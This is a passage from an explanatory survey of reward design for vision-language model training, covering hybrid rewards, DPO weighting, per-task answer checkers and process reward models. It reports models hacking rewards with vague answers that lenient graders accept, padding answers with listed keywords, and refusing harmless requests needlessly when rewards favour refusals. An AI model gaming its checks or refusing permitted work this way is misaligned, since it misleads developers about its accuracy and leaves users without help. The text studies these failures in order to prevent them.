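| BaseReward | 60.9 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 54.0 | 85.0 | 47.5 |

Training on BaseReward alone made the model better at conversation and slightly worse at maths, while training on the rule did the opposite. The hybrid improved both. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Models also grade the conversation tests, so part of the gain there may come from the graders and BaseReward favouring the same kinds of answers.

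In the hybrid formula, $\sigma(r)$ is always below 1, so no answer can score higher than an exact match, however much BaseReward overrates it. But if the model never gives the known answer to a question, BaseReward alone determines which of the wrong answers becomes more likely. It also determines the score of a correct answer in different words, such as "There are three mugs" when the known answer is "Three".

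Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with R1-Reward, the generative reward model that reasons before it picks an answer. BaseReward did better on most benchmarks, including WildVision (54.0 against 51.4), but slightly worse on MathVista and MMBench. R1-Reward also needed much more computation, because it had to judge all 56 ordered pairs of the eight answers, and much of the training time was spent waiting for those judgments.

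### Weighting pairs by the reward margin

A reward model can also help DPO by showing which preference pairs have a clear winner. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues kept the human labels and used their critique-writing reward model to set DPO's $\beta$ separately for each pair. If $\delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, then

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

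with $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and default values of 0.5 for both $w$ and $k$. A margin of 0.8 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.116, and a margin of 4 gives 0.143. The researchers keep $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.15. At the start of training, the size of a pair's push on the model is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pairs count for at most 1.5 times as much as the least clear ones.

Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the MM-RLHF data with this weighting raised its WildVision win rate from 15.2% to 37.2% and its score on OCRBench, a text-reading test, from 62.3% to 69.3%. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. On MMHal-Bench, its average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08 as its answers became more informative, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. The pattern was similar in LLaVA-RLHF.

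Most of these gains probably come from the data, though Zhang and colleagues report that the weighting also improves on ordinary DPO. Setting $\beta$ from the answering model's own probabilities instead of the reward model's scores didn't help.

This use of a reward model is relatively safe because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model can't find new ones that the reward model scores too highly. The score also never reverses a human label. But if the reward model gives detailed answers higher scores and the labellers also prefer them, the weighting strengthens that preference.

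Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. Even with their best reward model, the results were far below those from training on the human-labelled pairs. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so the chosen answer was wrong however they were ranked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the human-labelled pairs also contain answers from stronger models.

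### Answers that fool the reward

When a VLM writes its own training answers, the reward model can miss errors in them. In early reinforcement learning runs for LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model missed some hallucinations. It had learned from answers that the VLM wrote before reinforcement learning, but it had to score answers that the VLM wrote during it.

Developers of text models had dealt with this by repeatedly collecting new human comparisons of the latest model's answers. Sun and colleagues considered that too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would make a weak reward model much better at checking images. They used captions and a length penalty instead.

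Checking a model's output against a reference answer doesn't prevent reward hacking if the check is too lenient. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, 2025) describes pilot runs in which language models compared a VLM's answers with reference answers. After more than 500 training iterations, the VLM answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and received a high reward. It also received a high reward for answering a physics question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

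Both answers are compatible with the reference. If the reference answer to the mug question is 3, "a correct number between 0 and 10" doesn't contradict it, so a grader that checks for contradictions will accept it. Ordinary answers rarely look like this, so testing the grader on them would probably not have revealed the weakness.

A bad checker for one type of question can also make the model worse at types that have good checkers, because all the training changes the same model. In one of the GLM-V Team's runs, the science and maths checker was good, but the checkers for general single-image and multi-image questions were not. The model found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the multi-image checker. After step 150, the science and maths reward stopped rising, and scores on tests such as MMMU and MathVista dropped sharply.

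### A checker for each kind of question

The GLM-V Team's main remedy was to write a separate checker for each kind of task. The strings "43" and "43.0" are the same number in a maths problem, but they are different text if the task is to copy what a sign says. The maths checker compares the values and gives full marks. For reading text, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

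where the edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace. Turning "43" into "43.0" takes two insertions and the longer string has four characters, so the reward is 0.5. For charts, the checker accepts numbers within a small relative error, except for years. For general image questions, it tries an exact match first and asks a model only if that fails.

The team made several other changes to leave less room for guessing and grading errors:

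- The VLM has to put its final answer between special markers, and the checker reads only that part. Having a language model find the answer in a long response had often failed.
- Multiple-choice questions with a unique answer became fill-in-the-blank questions, so that a lucky guess earns less often.
- Responses with long repetitions or a heavy mix of Chinese and English get a low reward.

The team also recommends unit tests, which are small examples with a known result that a developer runs whenever the checker changes. For a mug question with the reference 3, the checker should accept "3" and "three" and reject "4", "3 or 4" and "a correct number between 0 and 10". Unit tests only cover tricks that someone has thought of or already seen, so a developer also needs to read some of the highest-scoring answers during training and add any new trick to the tests.

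Reinforcement learning with the finished system improved GLM-4.5V's benchmark results by up to 10.6%. The team trained the model without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quality of the checkers mattered more than usual.

### Measuring reward hacking

The GLM examples show that hacking happens but not how often. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of their questions pair an image with a request that is either harmless, so the model should answer, or risky, so it should refuse. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example answers, then trained it with GRPO on one of three rewards:

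- **Outcome-only** looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and knows whether the request is risky. It ignores the content of the answer.
- **Answer-aware** also gives up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware** adds points for mentioning things from a list of what the image shows, and takes off points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

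The outcome-only reward deliberately favours refusals. On a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If a model gives a request a probability $p$ of being risky, refusing is better on average when

$$6p > 3(1-p)$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one third. A penalty of 0.01 points per word makes short refusals more attractive still. For a harmless question about mugs, "Three" and "Four" earn the same.

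To find failures, Yao and colleagues had a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, read the image, the request, a reference answer and the trained model's response. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, it ignored the question, refused without need or was too cautious to be useful. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label:

$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking})$$

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the reward. The newly rewarded failure rate therefore counts only the responses that score higher on the training reward than the response of the model before reinforcement learning:

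$$\text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}})$$

If the judge labels 400 of 1,000 responses as hacking, the RHR is 40%. If the reward rose on 500 questions and 250 of those responses are hacking, the NRFR is 50%. Among the other 500 responses, 30% are hacking, so hacking is more common where the reward rose. Yao and colleagues found an NRFR above the RHR for the smallest and largest models, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

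They conclude that training creates new failures. The NRFR alone doesn't prove this, because it doesn't check whether the earlier response was also a failure. If a model replaced a long needless refusal with a shorter one, the reward would rise and the new response would count toward the NRFR. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which the same VLM scored both responses from 0 to 10. After training on the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's response scored lower than before on 54.9% of the questions.

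### Keyword checks and VLM judges

The table shows the reward hacking rate on 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

| Parameters | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, and so did models whose reward compared the response with a reference answer. With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every size, but even the largest model gave a worse response than before on 26.4% of the questions. Adding borderline requests raised the hacking rate of the smallest model from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward.

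The keyword check on visual evidence made hacking slightly worse. Each increase is only about 7 to 11 responses, which could be chance, but the direction is the same at all four sizes. The formulas also show how a model can exploit the check. Both the penalty for unsupported words and the bonus for evidence depend on which words appear, not on what the answer claims:

$$\text{penalty} = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{unsupported words}}{\text{content words}} \qquad \text{bonus} = 1.5\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed words mentioned}}{\text{words on the list}}}$$

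The reward multiplies the penalty by 0.8 and the bonus by 0.5. For example, suppose a model answers "There are four white mugs on the wooden table", the reference gives three, and a list of ten words includes all the answer's content words except "four". One of the five content words is unsupported, which lowers the reward by 0.32 points. If the model adds five more words from the list, this deduction falls to 0.16, because only one in ten content words is now wrong. The evidence bonus rises by 0.24, and the extra length subtracts 0.05. In total, the reward rises by about 0.35 points, although the answer still gives the wrong count.

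Yao and colleagues tested a better check on questions about charts. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B rated each response against the image as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. This lowered the hacking rate to 8.5%, from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They attribute the difference between the keyword check's results and the VLM judge's to the reliability of the check. That is plausible, but they tested the keyword check on safety questions and the VLM judge on charts, so the task may also have affected the results. In the chart test, the same VLM gave the reward and judged the final responses, so the model may have learned what this particular judge accepts.

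The chart questions also give the clearest example of a reward that rises with little improvement in accuracy. When the model was rewarded only for the format of its responses, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value. A developer who plotted only the reward would think training was going very well. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred questions with known answers during training would reveal the problem.

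How often a model hacks the reward also depends on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took a point off most other responses. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO, depending on model size, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. If one of eight responses contains the phrase and the others lose a point each, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the advantage to about 2.6. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the hacking rate was 67.2% for the model with 2 billion parameters and 45.5% for the one with 8 billion.

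The rewards in all these results were automated rules and checks, not models trained on preferences, so the rates don't show how often a model would hack a learned reward such as BaseReward. The final judge was also a VLM rather than people, so the counts leave out any failure it can't recognise.

### Preference rewards and known answers

A check against a known answer is usually the better reward when a question has one short correct answer. A learned preference reward is more useful when many answers are acceptable but some are clearer or more helpful than others. The BaseReward results fit this pattern, since exact matching helped most with maths and the learned reward helped most with conversation.

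| Task | Suitable reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, yes-or-no questions | Match with the known answer | Vague answers that a lenient grader accepts |
| Reading a value from a chart | Match within a tolerance | Wrong units, or a tolerance that accepts the wrong year |
| Copying text from an image | Edit distance | Partial credit for a wrong digit that changes the meaning |
| Explaining a chart | Learned preference, plus checks of the main values | Persuasive explanations with false details |
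| Describing a photo | Learned preference, plus a check of the claims | Longer descriptions with more invented objects |

To use a reward based on known answers, the developer needs those answers only for the training questions. The model can then apply what it has learned about counting to new photos that users upload. Choosing among several answers to a user's own question still requires a learned reward.

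Some open-ended tasks have a checkable part, and the GLM-V Team deliberately looked for such tasks. A video caption is hard to grade, for example, but a program can check whether a model has found the moment when an event happens. Similarly, a developer could train a model to describe kitchens and, separately, to answer questions about how many mugs each one contains.

Training only on known answers also has drawbacks. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained with the exact-match rule, its win rate on WildVision fell from 48.4% to 46.4%, perhaps because the rule doesn't reward helpful explanations. A matching final answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. For example, if a photo shows three white mugs, a model might describe two white mugs and a blue one, then answer three. The words of the wrong description would earn the same reward as the correct count.

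### Penalising the wrong claim

One solution is to judge each claim in a response separately. A process reward model scores the steps of a response instead of only its result. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou et al., 2026) presents one called Perceval, which looks for errors in what the response says about the image. It reads the image, the question and the response, writes out a check of each claim, and lists the exact words that are wrong. For the example above, it should list the words about the blue mug.

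To train Perceval, Min and colleagues collected mostly questions that require finding a particular object in a large image. Open VLMs wrote the responses, and a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the errors. Versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters then learned to imitate these annotations.

In ordinary GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage $\hat{A}$. Min and colleagues lower it for the tokens that Perceval lists:

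$$\hat{A}'_t = \hat{A} - \alpha\, m_t\, |\hat{A}|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a listed token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If six of eight responses give the right number of mugs, the advantages are again about 0.58 for a right count and −1.73 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the words about a blue mug get an advantage of 0.29 in a response with the right count and −2.60 in one with the wrong count.

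The formula limits what Perceval can correct. Even with $\alpha = 1$, a false claim in a response with a positive advantage gets an advantage of 0, so training stops encouraging the claim but doesn't directly discourage it. If all eight responses give the right count, or all give the wrong one, every advantage is 0 and the penalty disappears, however many false claims Perceval finds. Subtracting a fixed amount for each listed token would avoid this, but it would also make Perceval's own mistakes more harmful.

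Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method improved the 3-billion-parameter model by about 4% on visual search, 3% on maths and charts, and 1% on other perception tests. Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions, so the gain in maths suggests that seeing more accurately also helps with reasoning. Some results are based on few questions. On one part of the V* visual search test, accuracy rose from 86.95% to 90.43%, or four more correct answers out of 115.

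Perceval can also correct a response after training. When it finds an error, the program cuts the response just before the first wrong word and has the answering model continue from there, repeating this several times if necessary. In a variant, the program adds a short note about the error before the model continues. Min and colleagues report that this consistently beats majority voting over several responses.

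A model can still learn to exploit a reward for separate claims. Like the claim checks in RLAIF-V, Perceval doesn't penalise omissions, so a model may learn to make fewer or vaguer claims. Perceval and the answering models also come from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL, and may share blind spots. But if Perceval detects a fourth mug that isn't there, a response that correctly reports three may lose part of its reward.
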